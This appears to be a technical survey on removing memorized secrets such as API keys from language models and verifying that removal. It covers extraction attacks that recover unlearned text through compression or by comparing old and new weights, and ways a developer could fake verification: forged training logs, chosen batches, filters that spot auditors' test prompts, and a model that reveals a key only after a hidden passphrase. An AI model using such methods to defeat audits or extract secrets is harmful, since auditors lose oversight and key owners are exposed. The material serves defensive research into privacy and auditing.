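Developers often compress a model by *quantization*, which rounds every weight to one of a small number of values. With four bits per weight, there are only 16 possible values. If neighboring values are 0.02 apart and unlearning has moved a weight by 0.001, the edited weight will round to a different value from the original only about 5% of the time. Quantizing the edited model may therefore produce nearly the same model as quantizing the original, with the key still in it.

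Xu and colleagues list quantization among the known ways to recover unlearned content. In their own comparison, however, quantization, clever prompts and worked examples all failed when unlearning had damaged the whole model. Only retraining reliably restored those models. Quantization's failure is consistent with the fact that rounding can't undo large changes to the weights.

Another form of compression, *pruning*, sets some of the weights to zero. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on reconstructing unlearned text, reports that pruning half the weights of an edited Llama 2 model lowered its perplexity on the removed sentences from 16.07 to 5.07. This means the sentences became easier to predict, so pruning partly undid the unlearning. Compression uses only the edited weights, so anything it brings back must still have been in them. A developer who tests an edited model and then compresses it for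 release has to repeat the tests on the compressed version.

### Comparing the old and new models

An attacker who has the models from before and after a removal can look for text that is likely under the first model but not the second. This can work even after exact unlearning, because retraining guarantees only that the new weights don't depend on the key, and the old weights still do.

According to TRACE, Wu and colleagues showed in 2025 that removed text can be recovered after exact unlearning. Their method assumes that the attacker knows how the text began, and it recovers the rest from the difference between the model's probabilities before and after unlearning. That assumption is realistic for some keys because they appear in known projects or start with a fixed prefix.

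TRACE needs no such knowledge. It relies on which words in the model's vocabulary the edit affected and which texts became less likely. The researchers first fine-tuned models on news sentences or on questions and answers about invented authors, then removed eight texts at a time. For news sentences removed from Llama 2 7B with NPO, they reconstructed 95% exactly. They reconstructed 37.5% when they ranked candidates by the old model's probabilities alone, without comparing them with the edited model's. With 128 texts removed at once, the method still recovered 74%.

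A test on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, compared approximate unlearning with retraining:

| How the developer removed the text | What the attacker saw | Sentences reconstructed exactly |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | Both sets of weights | 51.25% |
| NPO | Token probabilities from both models | 27.5% |
| Retraining without the text | Both models | 5% |

Retraining was much safer than NPO but didn't eliminate the risk. The difference suggests that NPO leaves traces of its own, because it computes each change to the weights from the text it is supposed to remove. More unlearning had little effect on the attack, but stronger memorization made it more successful. The success rate rose from 51% to 84% when the original model had trained on the sentences for six passes instead of four.

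These results are for verbatim text, but it was fluent English, which helps the search. A random key is harder to assemble from its parts, so the success rate for keys could be much lower. The models had also learned the sentences through several passes of fine-tuning on a small dataset, which probably makes the sentences easier to recover than text from a large pretraining dataset.

The defenses that the TRACE researchers tried were of limited use:

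| Defense | Effect on reconstruction | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Adding noise during unlearning | Average overlap with the original text fell from 0.88 to 0.41 at the highest noise level | Unlearning became less effective |
| Keeping only the largest 1% of each weight update | Overlap stayed at 0.82 | Unlearning largely failed |
| Further training on up to 500 other texts | Partial reduction | The attacker needs more computing power |
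| Compressing the edited model to four bits | None, with 95% still reconstructed | The edit itself may weaken |

The noise was improvised and had no proof behind it. Certified unlearning wouldn't solve this problem either, because it only guarantees that the new model is similar to a retrained one and doesn't cover an attacker who also has the old model. Differential privacy can help because it limits how much the old model reveals.

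A developer who has never released the weights can delete the old model, or at least restrict who can use it. *TRACE* notes that companies often keep earlier versions for audits or in case an update goes wrong. Checkpoint replay doesn't require keeping the version that memorized the key, because it starts from a checkpoint saved before the key appeared. But if the developer has published the weights, anyone may have a copy, and later edits won't change those copies.

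An edit stored as a separate adapter carries a similar risk. Switching off BLADE's adapter restores the original model, which Toufikuzzaman and colleagues mention as an advantage. If the developer distributes the original weights and the adapter separately, anyone who receives them can restore the original model too.

### Real keys

None of these recovery studies tested real credentials. The closest evidence comes from random birth years, invented names and memorized sentences, and each differs from a key in an important way. The birth years were random but short, and the models had learned them in fine-tuning. The models had to reproduce long sentences exactly, but those sentences were not random.

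A better test would use random keys instead of working ones. Researchers could plant the keys in pretraining data, varying the number of copies, and remove them from the model after training. They would then train the edited model on some of the removed keys and rank each of the others among unused keys of the same format. If several ranked near the top, that would show the information had survived. The Hubble models would be a good place to start because their training data already includes planted identification strings.

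## How could an outsider verify that a key is gone?

After removing a key, a developer can claim to have followed a certain procedure, such as retraining the model without the key, or can claim that nobody can obtain the key from the weights. The key's owner cares about whether anyone can obtain it, but an outsider can check the procedure much more rigorously.

Retraining guarantees that the key is gone, as long as the data and the random choices in training are independent of the key. Approximate edits don't guarantee this, so even proof that a developer ran one doesn't show that the key is gone.

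Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) survey verification methods in *Towards Reliable Forgetting*. They distinguish checks on a model's responses from checks on its weights or training records. They cite work in which a model passed one check and failed another, and warn that a company could publish only the results that suit it.

### Why the weights can't show which data produced them

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed that inspecting the final weights cannot, in general, prove that a certain file played no part in them. Different datasets can lead to the same weights, or to weights so close that a verifier would accept them as the same.

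Each weight update uses the average gradient of a batch of b examples. If the individual gradients have a total variance of σ², the average for a random batch differs from its expected value by ε or more with a probability of at most

σ² / (bε²)

Two large batches with no examples in common produce nearly the same update. A developer who wants to hide a file can look for a batch without it that gives almost the same update, and enter that batch in the training record in place of the real one. Thudi and colleagues call this *forging*.

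They tried it on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. To replace an update that had used a particular image, they drew many random batches from the other images and kept the batch whose update was closest to the original. With batches of 1,000 images, the resulting weights differed from the original weights by about 10⁻⁶. When they drew from a pool of 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the dataset, the difference was still below 10⁻⁴.

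A developer could therefore leave a model unchanged and present a plausible training history in which the file never appeared. Thudi and colleagues conclude that developers can prove unlearning only by letting others inspect the procedure. This applies to certified unlearning too, since its guarantee holds only if the developer ran the certified algorithm.

For random keys, the weights can still provide evidence that a key was in the training data. If a model gives a 128-bit key a probability of 2⁻¹⁰, information about the key almost certainly entered training, whatever the record shows. A low probability doesn't prove that the key was absent, because a model can train on a key without memorizing it.

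### What testing can rule out

Suppose a tester sends n prompts, drawn independently from some collection, and the key never appears. If each query produced the key with probability p, the chance of n failures in a row would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% confidence limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Limit on the success rate | Queries needed without a hit | Time at 1,000 queries a second |
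|---|---|---|
| 3 in a million (about 2⁻¹⁸) | 1 million | 17 minutes |
| 2⁻⁴⁰ | 3.3 trillion | About 105 years |
| 2⁻¹²⁸ | 10³⁹ | About 3 × 10²⁸ years |

The limit applies only to the tester's own mix of prompts. If one prompt in a billion produces the key every time, a million random queries will almost certainly miss it. An attacker who knows which project the key came from may try that prompt first.

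A tester who can read token probabilities can instead rank the key by probability among unused keys, as the exposure measure does. The tester can repeat this for every known file that contained the key, varying how much of the preceding code is in the prompt, and again after training the model further on unrelated text.

Nobody can compute the probability a model gives the key after every possible prompt. A dishonest developer could train a model to reveal the key only after a random 128-bit passphrase, which no feasible amount of prompting would find.

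### Planted keys

An auditor can test a removal method by planting canaries. Before training, the auditor adds files containing random keys. Later, the auditor asks the developer to remove half of them, chosen at random, and ranks each removed key among unused keys of the same format. If the removal is complete, the ranks should be spread evenly. If 100 removed canaries all look like unused keys, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 3% on the method's failure rate for keys of that kind.

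Real keys may differ from canaries. The auditor knows where every copy of a canary is, but a real key may have copies that nobody has found. Canaries also have to be in the data before training starts, so they can't help audit an existing model that was trained without them. And a developer who recognizes the canaries can remove them more carefully than real keys.

For image classifiers, data owners can plant pictures with a hidden pattern and a wrong label, later request their removal, and check whether the pattern still triggers the wrong answer. *TruVRF* (2024) notes that this check is less accurate when the company uses a defense against such patterns, because the defense can weaken the pattern's effect without removing the data. Canary keys have a similar weakness, since an ordinary secret scanner might redact them before training.

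In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) use planted data to test how small an unlearning method's ε can be. They divide some of the training data into groups. In each run, they train a model on a random half of the groups, unlearn that half, and try to tell from the finished model which groups it was trained on. After perfect unlearning, they could only guess. If they do better than chance, a formula converts their success rate into a lower limit on ε with 95% confidence.

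| Unlearning method | Lower limit on ε, images | Lower limit on ε, Shakespeare text |
|---|---|---|
| One-step correction based on the curvature of the loss | 142.5 | 4.2 |
| Further training on the retain set | 81.5 | 16.1 |
| Gradient ascent, then training on the retain set | 79.5 | 0.2 |
| Koloskova and colleagues' certified method | About 0 | Not tested |

The curvature method has a proof, but only for bowl-shaped losses, and neural networks don't have those. The audit exposed the gap clearly. An ε of 142.5 is too large to guarantee anything even for a random 128-bit key. (The analysis assumes δ = 0, so it doesn't directly refute a claim that allows a nonzero δ.)

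A low result is much less informative. Gradient ascent has no guarantee, yet it scored only 0.2 on text. The certified method scored about 0 even with a nominal ε of 100,000, which guarantees nothing. That test used six groups and 100 runs. By the paper's formula, even perfect guesses in every run would have given a lower limit of only about 3.2, so the audit could not have contradicted a claim of ε = 5.

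Each result also took at least 60 rounds of training and unlearning, which is feasible for a small image classifier but not for a large language model. And the audit tests a method, so a developer could pass the audit and then never apply the method to the owner's key.

### Faking the right answers

A company that controls a model's answers can make it look as if the model has forgotten something. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, built two such deceptions for image classifiers. To fake forgetting a whole class of images, they retrained only the final layer so that the model gave confused answers for that class. To fake forgetting individual images, they left the model unchanged, intercepted those images when a tester submitted them, and returned the model's answers for similar images it had never trained on.

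Both deceptions were tested against three checks, which measured accuracy, signs that an image had been in the training data, and changes in the model's answers. The fake removals passed 97.0% of the time for whole classes and 97.7% for individual images. A language-model developer could try to fake a removal in the same way, with a filter that detects the owner's test prompts.

Zhou and colleagues propose looking inside the model instead. Their auditor runs the original and edited models on the images to be forgotten and compares the internal activations in four ways:

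- whether different units are active;
- how far the internal representation of each image has moved;
- whether its nearest neighbors have changed;
- how well it still fits in among other images of its class.

The auditor makes the same comparison for images the model was supposed to keep, so that a general change in the model doesn't count as forgetting. At least two of the four measures must show an unusual change. This check was correct for 98.9% of class requests and 94.9% of individual-image requests, and it rejected more than 99% of the fakes. It also rejected most models that the researchers had trained further on the images to be forgotten, so it doesn't accept just any change.

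The check is less convincing for keys. Zhou and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and their requests to remove individual images covered 10% of the training data, whereas a key is a few tokens among trillions. When they carried out only 75% of a request, the check still accepted 84% of the class removals and 65% of the individual-image removals. If a partial removal misses some copies of a key, the model could still retain it.

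The auditor also needs the original model, which still contains the key, and has to trust the software that runs both models to report the activations accurately. Zhou and colleagues' method does not cover the security of that software. A company willing to fake answers could fake activations too, unless the auditor controls the computer that runs the models.

### An audit that leaves the data in place

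Tiwary and colleagues argue that companies owe users evidence of deletion. For each text of N tokens, they measure how much less likely the edited model finds it than the original model did:

G = (1/N) · Σ [log p_original(token) − log p_edited(token)]

The audit score is the chance that a randomly chosen removed text has a larger G than a randomly chosen retained one. A score of 0.5 means G doesn't distinguish the two groups, and a score of 1 means every removed text has a larger G than every retained one.

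Some unlearning methods scored poorly, so the researchers added a training stage called GapWiden, which increases G for the removed texts and keeps it near zero for the rest. A second stage, GapVeil, runs when people use the model. It drafts an answer with the original model and calculates G for the draft. If G is above a threshold, GapVeil rejects the draft, blocks the words in it, and tries again.

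In a test with invented authors, the two stages raised the average audit score of eleven methods from 0.944 to 0.997. On news articles the score rose from 0.846 to 0.993, but the measure of retained knowledge fell from 0.569 to 0.380.

Even a nearly perfect audit score doesn't show that a key has left a company's servers, because GapVeil answers from the original model, whose weights still hold everything it memorized. The edited model only helps decide which drafts to reject. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* would class this as suppression, not removal.

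The score is also relative. It reaches 1 if every removed text has a larger G than every retained text, however small the difference, so even a score of 1 doesn't limit the probability that the model still assigns to a key. And the company calculates the score from two models that the user can't inspect.

GapWiden can also make a random key so unlikely that it stands out. It pushes the average G to 6, which makes each token about 400 times less likely. If the original model knew a 30-token key almost perfectly, the edited model would give it a probability of about 2⁻²⁶⁰, compared with 2⁻¹²⁸ for a random guess. Tiwary and colleagues warn that someone who obtained either model's weights might be able to extract the deleted data, and they consider the method unsuitable for models with public weights.

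### Proving that a procedure took place

An outsider who can't settle the question by testing the model can ask for evidence of how the developer produced it. This evidence takes three main forms:

| Evidence | What it can establish | What the outsider still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Signed training log | The developer hasn't changed the record since signing it, and the steps that the outsider reruns are correct | The steps nobody reran, and the completeness of the record |
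| Attested hardware | A certain program ran on certain inputs | The chip's maker, the program and the choice of inputs |
| Cryptographic proof | The new weights are the exact result of an agreed calculation | That the calculation removes the key, and that its inputs were the right ones |

A verifier can check a training log by starting from a recorded checkpoint, repeating the logged steps, and seeing whether they lead to the next checkpoint, allowing for small differences between hardware. A forger can exploit this allowance to make a false log pass.

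Existing forgeries may be easy to catch, however. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured ordinary hardware error for several kinds of network and found that forged batches often caused errors several orders of magnitude larger. A verifier who sets the tolerance at the level of ordinary error would therefore reject such forgeries.

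Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, give a theoretical reason why good forgeries are rare. Under certain conditions, the volume of data points that can imitate a given gradient to within ε shrinks at least as fast as

ε^((d − r)/2)

Here, d is the number of dimensions of the data, and r is the number of directions in which the gradient barely changes. If d − r is 20, making the tolerance ten times stricter reduces the limit by a factor of ten billion. A forger would need very unusual data, which statistical tests might detect. However, the analysis treats data as continuous numbers, while text consists of discrete tokens.

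A verifier also has to check the right steps. Suppose a key was in five of 100,000 training batches and the developer forged the steps for those five. If the verifier reran 1,000 steps chosen at random, the sample would include a forged step only about 5% of the time.

### Genuine retraining with chosen batches

*Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a deception that works even if the verifier reruns every step and tolerates no error. The developer retrains the model without the removed data, but chooses each batch so that its update is close to the one the original batch would have produced. To do this, the developer can try many batches and keep the one with the closest update, or replace each removed example with the most similar remaining example of the same class. Rerunning the steps in the log reveals no discrepancy because the developer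 actually performed them.

For a random key, this breaks the assumption that the random choices in training are independent of the key. If the developer picks the best of M candidate batches, the choice can carry up to log₂ M bits about the key. With 1,000 candidates, that is about 10 bits per step, so 13 steps could in principle carry a full 128-bit key. None of these studies tested whether ordinary text chosen this way could teach a model a random key.

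A developer could rule this out by publishing a hash of the cleaned dataset, fixing the training settings, and deriving the starting weights and batches from a public random number drawn afterwards. Neither could then depend on the key. *zkUnlearner* (2025) also proposes defenses against both ways of choosing batches, as part of a system of cryptographic proofs.

### Attested hardware

Some processors can run a program in an isolated area that even the computer's owner can't inspect or alter. In a process called *attestation*, the chip then uses a secret built in by its manufacturer to sign a statement of which program it ran. Zhang and colleagues describe a system by Weng and others that uses one such technology, Intel SGX, to produce a proof of unlearning, so that the verifier no longer has to allow for rounding errors.

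Attestation requires far less computing power than a cryptographic proof, because the chip only has to run the program and sign the result. But large language models train on thousands of chips, and the attestation would have to cover all of them and the connections between them. Anyone who extracts a chip's secret can sign false statements. A valid attestation also doesn't rule out an overlooked copy of the key in the training dataset.

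### Cryptographic proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone verify that a calculation is correct without seeing its private inputs. The developer first publishes a *commitment* to the old weights and another to the new ones. Each commitment hides the weights but prevents the developer from substituting different ones later. The developer then uses the proof to show that the agreed calculation turns the old weights into the new ones.

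*ZK-APEX* (Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues, 2025) introduces an edit simple enough to prove this way. In its setting, a company wants to check that users' devices have removed certain data from their customized copies of a model. The company publishes a list of weights to set to zero, which in the main test covered 4% of the weights in certain layers. Each device zeroes those weights and adjusts the rest by a fixed formula that preserves its customization.

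They measured the cost of proving this edit for ViT-B/16, an image classifier with about 86 million weights, and estimated the cost for other methods by scaling up from smaller calculations:

| Procedure | Time to produce the proof | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| ZK-APEX | 2 hours | 0.4 gigabytes |
| One pass of gradient ascent | 4.9 million hours | 58 terabytes |
| Full retraining | 25 million hours | 298 terabytes |

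Twenty-five million hours is about 2,850 years on the researchers' machine, for a model much smaller than most language models. So the procedure that would guarantee a key's removal would take far too long to prove with their system.

The proof that is practical to compute covers an approximate edit. Maheri and colleagues state that forgetting is "not a cryptographic guarantee" and has to be tested separately. They tested it on OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million weights. Its accuracy on the kind of code it was supposed to forget fell from 65.3% to 61.8%, close to the 61.5% of a retrained model. This accuracy is an average over ordinary code, so it doesn't show whether a particular key survived. The researchers did not report how much computation the proof needs for the language model.

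This evidence helps the owner only if it concerns the model people actually use. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can compare the file with the commitment. If the model is available only as an online service, the developer could train a clean model for the auditor and keep serving the old one. To rule this out, the developer would have to prove or attest that the service's answers come from the committed weights.

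Even then, a copy of the old model may remain on a disk. Maheri and colleagues state that their guarantee doesn't cover the deletion of old copies, and a proof about a new set of weights can't show that no older set exists.

### Testing for a key without revealing it

Anyone who tests a model for a key has to give the model that key. The key's owner can do this on their own computer if the weights are public. Otherwise, they have to send the key to the company that runs the model, where it may end up in server logs or future training data.

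Hiding the key among decoys does little to protect it. If the owner submits it in a list with 999 random keys, anyone who sees the list can try all 1,000. Making the search as hard as guessing a 40-bit secret would take about a trillion decoys.

A hash works better for searching the training data. The owner sends a hash of the key, and the company hashes every string of the right format in its dataset and looks for a match. Nobody can feasibly recover a random 128-bit key from its hash, and a company that finds a match already had the key. As with hashed placeholders, this isn't safe for most passwords.

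The hash doesn't help with testing the weights, because calculating the key's probability requires its actual characters. One solution is for the owner to encrypt the key so that only an approved test program running on attested hardware can read it. The program would return only the key's rank among random alternatives.

Proofs can reveal information too. In ZK-APEX, the published list of weights depends on the data that the company wants removed. Maheri and colleagues suggest adding differential privacy to the list so that nobody can use it to reconstruct that data.

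### When a deletion is visible

Evidence that a company deleted data is also evidence that it once had the data. Tiwary and colleagues measured how well an outsider who sees only a model's answers could distinguish answers about deleted data from other answers. Their scale runs from 0 (the outsider can't tell them apart) to 0.5 (the outsider can tell them apart perfectly). The eleven unlearning methods they tested scored between 0.10 and 0.37.

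GapWiden made deletions easier to audit but also easier to notice. For two of the methods, the outsider's score rose from 0.11 to 0.26 and from 0.10 to 0.30. GapVeil brought the score down to between 0.11 and 0.15 for all the methods, but it did so by answering from the original model.

A visible deletion matters more for passwords than for random keys. An attacker with access to token probabilities can easily check a million common passwords for one with a strangely low probability, but nobody can search all 2¹²⁸ possible keys this way.

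A public record of deletions also carries a risk if it names the file that contained a key, because attackers would then know which old copies of the project to look for and which prompts to try on earlier versions of the model. A developer could instead combine each request with a random number, publish a hash of the result, and give the number only to the owner. The owner could then confirm that the request is in the record, while other readers would learn nothing about the file.

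## Is it enough to block the output or revoke the key?

A key's owner can make it useless, even though an outsider can rarely confirm that a model no longer contains it. Most services let customers create a new key and *revoke* the old one, which means the service stops accepting it. The old string may stay in the weights for years, but it will no longer give access to the service.

Replacing the key with a new random one also comes with a proof. The model finished training before the new key existed, so the guarantee for keys that never entered training applies. It covers every copy of the model, including published weights and forgotten checkpoints, as long as the owner doesn't leak the new key too.

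### Checking that a key no longer works

The issuer can look up a key's status in its own records. Anyone who has the key can also test it on the service, as some secret scanners do. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) tested keys from 14 providers this way, using harmless requests such as asking which account a key belongs to.

One rejected request doesn't prove that a revoked key has stopped working, because a revocation takes time to reach all of a large service's servers. *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* (Leon, 2026) reports tests for the security company Aikido in which ten deleted Google keys kept working for between 8 and 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. One minute after deletion, Google accepted 79% of the requests in one trial and 5% in another. One other type of Google credential stopped working after about a minute, and another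 after about five seconds. Google at first declined to change this, then reopened the report in May 2026. Even when revocation takes 23 minutes, it is much faster than retraining a large model.

### How long leaked keys keep working

Revocation protects only owners who revoke their keys, and many don't. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub code in 2025. When the company retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and over 64% a year later. GitGuardian reports that 77% of secrets leaked in 2025 still worked, so owners who don't revoke a key soon after the leak seem unlikely to do so later.

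The report attributes this to the work of replacing a key, which may be in build systems, several repositories and outside contractors' settings. Replacing it can also break anything that still uses the old key.

Training data also contains many working credentials. *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) describes a scan of 400 terabytes of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages used to train many models. The scan found 11,908 working credentials on 2.76 million pages, and 63% of them were on more than one page. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey) describes a later scan of the public datasets on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. That scan found 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 datasets. Someone had pasted one of them into a ChatGPT conversation, and it was in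 1,131 datasets, so revoking it once would disable all those copies.

Truffle Security, which published both scans, and GitGuardian both sell secret scanning, so each has a commercial interest in the problem looking large. The scans also count only keys that still work, and GitGuardian's retest starts with keys that worked when it found them, so both methods leave out keys that had already been revoked.

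In an academic study, Demir and colleagues found 1,748 working keys on the landing pages of about ten million websites. The keys had been exposed for an average of 12 months. But for services with distinctive key formats, most of the well-formed keys they found no longer worked. Only 18% of the OpenAI keys, 19% of the Amazon Web Services keys and 42% of the Stripe keys were still valid.

They then emailed the owners and checked the keys again:

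| Time since the first emails | Keys still on the websites | Keys still valid |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,405 | 1,175 |
| 14 days | 706 | 865 |
| 172 days | 1,019 | 660 |

Within two weeks, owners removed half of the keys from their websites but revoked only 26%. These shares are based on different starting totals, probably because three services blocked the researchers' validity checks. Deleting a key from a page does not remove it from archived copies or from models trained on the page. Some deleted keys later reappeared on the websites, probably by accident.

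### Where revocation fails

Many owners never learn that their keys leaked. Of the 53 who acknowledged the warning from Demir and colleagues, 39 had not known about the leak, and the researchers couldn't reach about 29% of the affected websites. With nearly 12,000 owners to contact, Leon went to the issuers instead, and they revoked several thousand keys. A model developer could scan its data before training and ask issuers to revoke any keys it finds. Revocation would protect the owners even if the model memorized their keys.

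This works only when a key has an outside issuer that can identify it. The password to a company's own database, for example, has no outside issuer. GitGuardian has no automatic way to check 46% of the secrets it rates as critical, a group that includes passwords and private keys.

Keys built into devices are harder to replace. If a manufacturer puts the same key in every unit of a product, revoking it disconnects all of them until each gets an update, and some may never get one. Mobile apps that accept only one server key have a similar problem.

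No single company can revoke a reused password everywhere. Changing it on one website doesn't change it on the others, and no website's operator knows where else a customer used it. The new password may also resemble the old one, in which case a model that memorized the old one can help someone guess the new one. The proof for replaced keys doesn't apply in that case, because the new password isn't independent of the training data.

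Revoking a private encryption key may not protect data that has already been sent. A website's *certificate* links the site to a public key, and the site keeps the matching private key secret. Revoking the certificate is meant to make browsers stop trusting those keys. But in older forms of web encryption, the private key can also decrypt past connections, so anyone who has the key and recorded the traffic can still read it. Newer connections avoid this by using temporary keys that both sides discard.

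Ferry, Valadon and colleagues (2026), in *Private Key Leaks in the Wild*, matched 42,690 leaked private keys to certificates and found 2,622 with a certificate still valid in September 2025. Only 9% of the owners they contacted replied. They then asked the issuers to revoke the certificates. By January 2026, the issuers had revoked 18.5% of the 2,622, another 58% had expired, and at least 84 still appeared valid.

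Nobody can reissue a birth date, a medical history or a fingerprint. If a model memorizes this kind of personal data, the person it describes has to rely on removal or on controls over the model's output.

Revocation also doesn't undo what a thief has already done. Demir and colleagues found a major bank's key that gave full access to several cloud services, including the one that stores the bank's other secrets. After a leak like that, the owner has to replace every key the leaked one could have exposed.

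### Blocking the output

When a key can't be revoked, the company running the model can check the model's output before users see it. The simplest check compares the output with a list of forbidden strings. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) describes one such method, MemFree, which rejects any token that would complete a listed run of n tokens, so the model has to choose another.

A filter can store its list compactly as a *Bloom filter*, a table of m bits that are all 0 at first. To add a run, the program hashes it in k different ways and sets the k resulting positions to 1. To check a run, it looks at the same positions, and if any of them is 0, the run isn't on the list. The filter therefore never misses a listed run, but after n entries it wrongly flags an unlisted one with a probability of about

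(1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

A Bloom filter with 10 bits per entry and 7 hashes has a false-positive rate of about 0.8%. With 30 bits and 21 hashes, the rate is below one in a million, and a million entries still take less than four megabytes.

Blocking a list of keys would rarely interfere with ordinary answers, but blocking all training text often would. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) reports that 16.9% of the reference summaries in one summarization benchmark contained a ten-token sequence in the filter.

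A filter that replaces single tokens protects a key poorly. Suppose the filter changes any token that would complete a ten-token run from a 30-token key, and the model returns to the memorized string after each change. The output would have tokens 10, 20 and 30 wrong and the other 27 right. The three missing tokens hold about 13 bits in total, so someone who knew which tokens were wrong would have about 7,000 combinations to try. A safer filter holds back the whole answer until a program has checked it.

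The filter's list also needs protection, because anyone who obtained it might be able to reconstruct the key piece by piece. Ten tokens of a random key hold only about 43 bits, few enough for a computer to try every combination. A hash of the whole key doesn't have this weakness.

Exact matching misses a key written in any other form. A model might put spaces between the characters, write the key backwards or spread it over several answers, and the reader could easily restore it. As with secret scanning, developers can add more forms to the list but can't cover them all. Allowing small differences helps only partly. In tests on passages from books, *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) counted an output as a near match if it differed from the original by at most five edits. Some clearly memorized outputs exceeded this limit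 because of punctuation and formatting alone.

A filter can even reveal what is on its list. If a service refuses to repeat one password but repeats similar ones, the refusal suggests the password is real. This matters little for a random key.

Filtering also offers no protection once the weights are public, because anyone can then run the model without the filter.

### A statistical guarantee on answers

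Filters usually have no stated error rate. *Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) provides one for a more flexible check. A second language model, the verifier, scores how well each draft answer avoids the forbidden information. If the score is below a threshold, the first model receives the verifier's reasons and writes another draft, up to T drafts in total.

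*Conformal prediction*, a statistical method for turning past errors into a guarantee, determines T. The developer takes m sample prompts and records how many drafts each one needs before the verifier accepts an answer. T is then the number in position

⌈(m + 1)(1 − α)⌉

when the counts are sorted from smallest to largest, where α is the failure rate the developer will tolerate. With 99 sample prompts and α = 0.1, T is the 90th smallest count. A new prompt of the same kind is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it needs no more than T drafts at least 90% of the time. If the verifier misjudges answers with probability ε, at least 1 − α − ε of the answers are truly acceptable. (The proof assumes that these errors don't depend on the answer.)

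The guarantee is an average over prompts drawn independently from the same source as the samples. It doesn't cover an attacker who chooses prompts likely to produce unacceptable answers, and it doesn't limit the risk to any particular key. The tests used α = 0.1, which permits one unacceptable answer in ten. If each of those answers revealed a key, an attacker who sent 20 independent prompts would have an 88% chance of obtaining one.

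A developer can choose a smaller α, but the formula needs at least 1/α − 1 sample prompts. A failure rate of one in a million would take about a million prompts, and a rate of 2⁻⁴⁰ would take about a trillion.

When no draft passes, the published procedure returns the highest-scoring one. For keys, a developer should make the system refuse to answer instead, so that a key can leak only if the verifier misses it. The verifier also needs either a list of keys, which a language model would need in readable form, or a general instruction to reject anything that looks like a key.

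Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method on famous people and hazardous topics, not on keys. Across ten pairs of models, the average score for avoiding information about selected people was 9.0 out of 10 with the method, compared with 6.1 for models that were only instructed to avoid the subject. The method used an average of 2.7 drafts per answer. It doesn't change the weights, and the researchers acknowledge that it can't protect against someone with direct access to them.

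### Keeping keys outside the model

A developer can avoid most of these problems by keeping the sensitive data out of the weights. The data stays in a database, and a program adds the relevant records to the model's input when a user needs them. Deleting a record is then an ordinary database operation. An auditor can search the database and its backups, search index and logs for the exact string before and after the deletion.

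The method works only if training never uses the records, so it can't help with a key that was already in the pretraining data. The developer also has to keep later conversations out of training, or at least redact them, because an answer may quote a record. The ChatGPT conversation that ended up in 1,131 datasets shows how far a key in a chat log can spread.

The model still has to learn how to use a database, and developers can teach it with invented records, which removes the risk that it memorizes real ones in the process. Even if they used real records, the model might store little about them, since Schwarzschild and colleagues found that a model stored almost nothing about a code it only had to copy from its input.

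The model can repeat a real record to the wrong person while the record is in its input. A program that makes requests for the model can avoid this by adding the key only after the model has written the request, so the model never receives the key.

Deletion is less straightforward when the memory stores numbers computed by the model instead of readable text. Ramesh (2026), in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, added a memory to Gemma 3 that records which conversational exchange each stored number came from. To delete an exchange, the program excludes its numbers and recalculates how much weight the remaining ones get. An independent recalculation gave almost exactly the same result, so an auditor can verify that the program made the edit.

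The edited memory still differed from one built without the exchange, because the model had computed later parts of the memory after processing the deleted text, and those parts kept traces of it. For some records, an attack could detect that the memory had once contained them. The safer option is to delete the exchange from the transcript and rerun the model on the rest. In Ramesh's timing tests, editing the memory was no faster than rebuilding it this way.

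## Do these results carry over to dangerous knowledge?

Developers also want to remove knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and they mostly use the same methods as for memorized text. But such knowledge differs from a random key in nearly every property that the arguments about keys rely on. The table compares a key with knowledge that would help someone make a pathogen:

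| Property | Random 128-bit key | Knowledge that would help make a pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About 30 tokens | Many facts and skills, with no fixed wording |
| Links to other text | None | Overlaps with ordinary biology and medicine |
| Sources | Copies of one string | Thousands of different documents |
| Can a model infer it from what remains? | No | Partly |
| Partial recall | Useless unless nearly complete | Often useful |
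| Test for its presence | Rank the key among unused ones | Ask questions about related topics |
| Revocation | Usually possible | Impossible |
| Legitimate need for the model to know it | None | Medical and biosecurity research |

Dangerous knowledge appears in too many documents to be redacted the way a program redacts a string. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep such knowledge out of a model from the start. They collected telltale terms from 24,453 example documents and found that 8.42% of their pretraining documents contained enough of those terms to be suspect.

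### Where the proofs fail

The strongest guarantee for a key assumes that nothing in the training depended on it. Deleting every document about a dangerous topic doesn't make the remaining data independent of the topic, because textbooks, medical papers and encyclopedia articles reflect the same facts of biology. A model trained on those may work out part of what the developer deleted.

The proof for keys also relies on knowing the chance of guessing a key without having seen it, which is 2⁻¹²⁸ for a random 128-bit key. There is no list of equally likely alternatives for how a virus behaves, so nobody can calculate how often a model that had never learned about the virus would be right.

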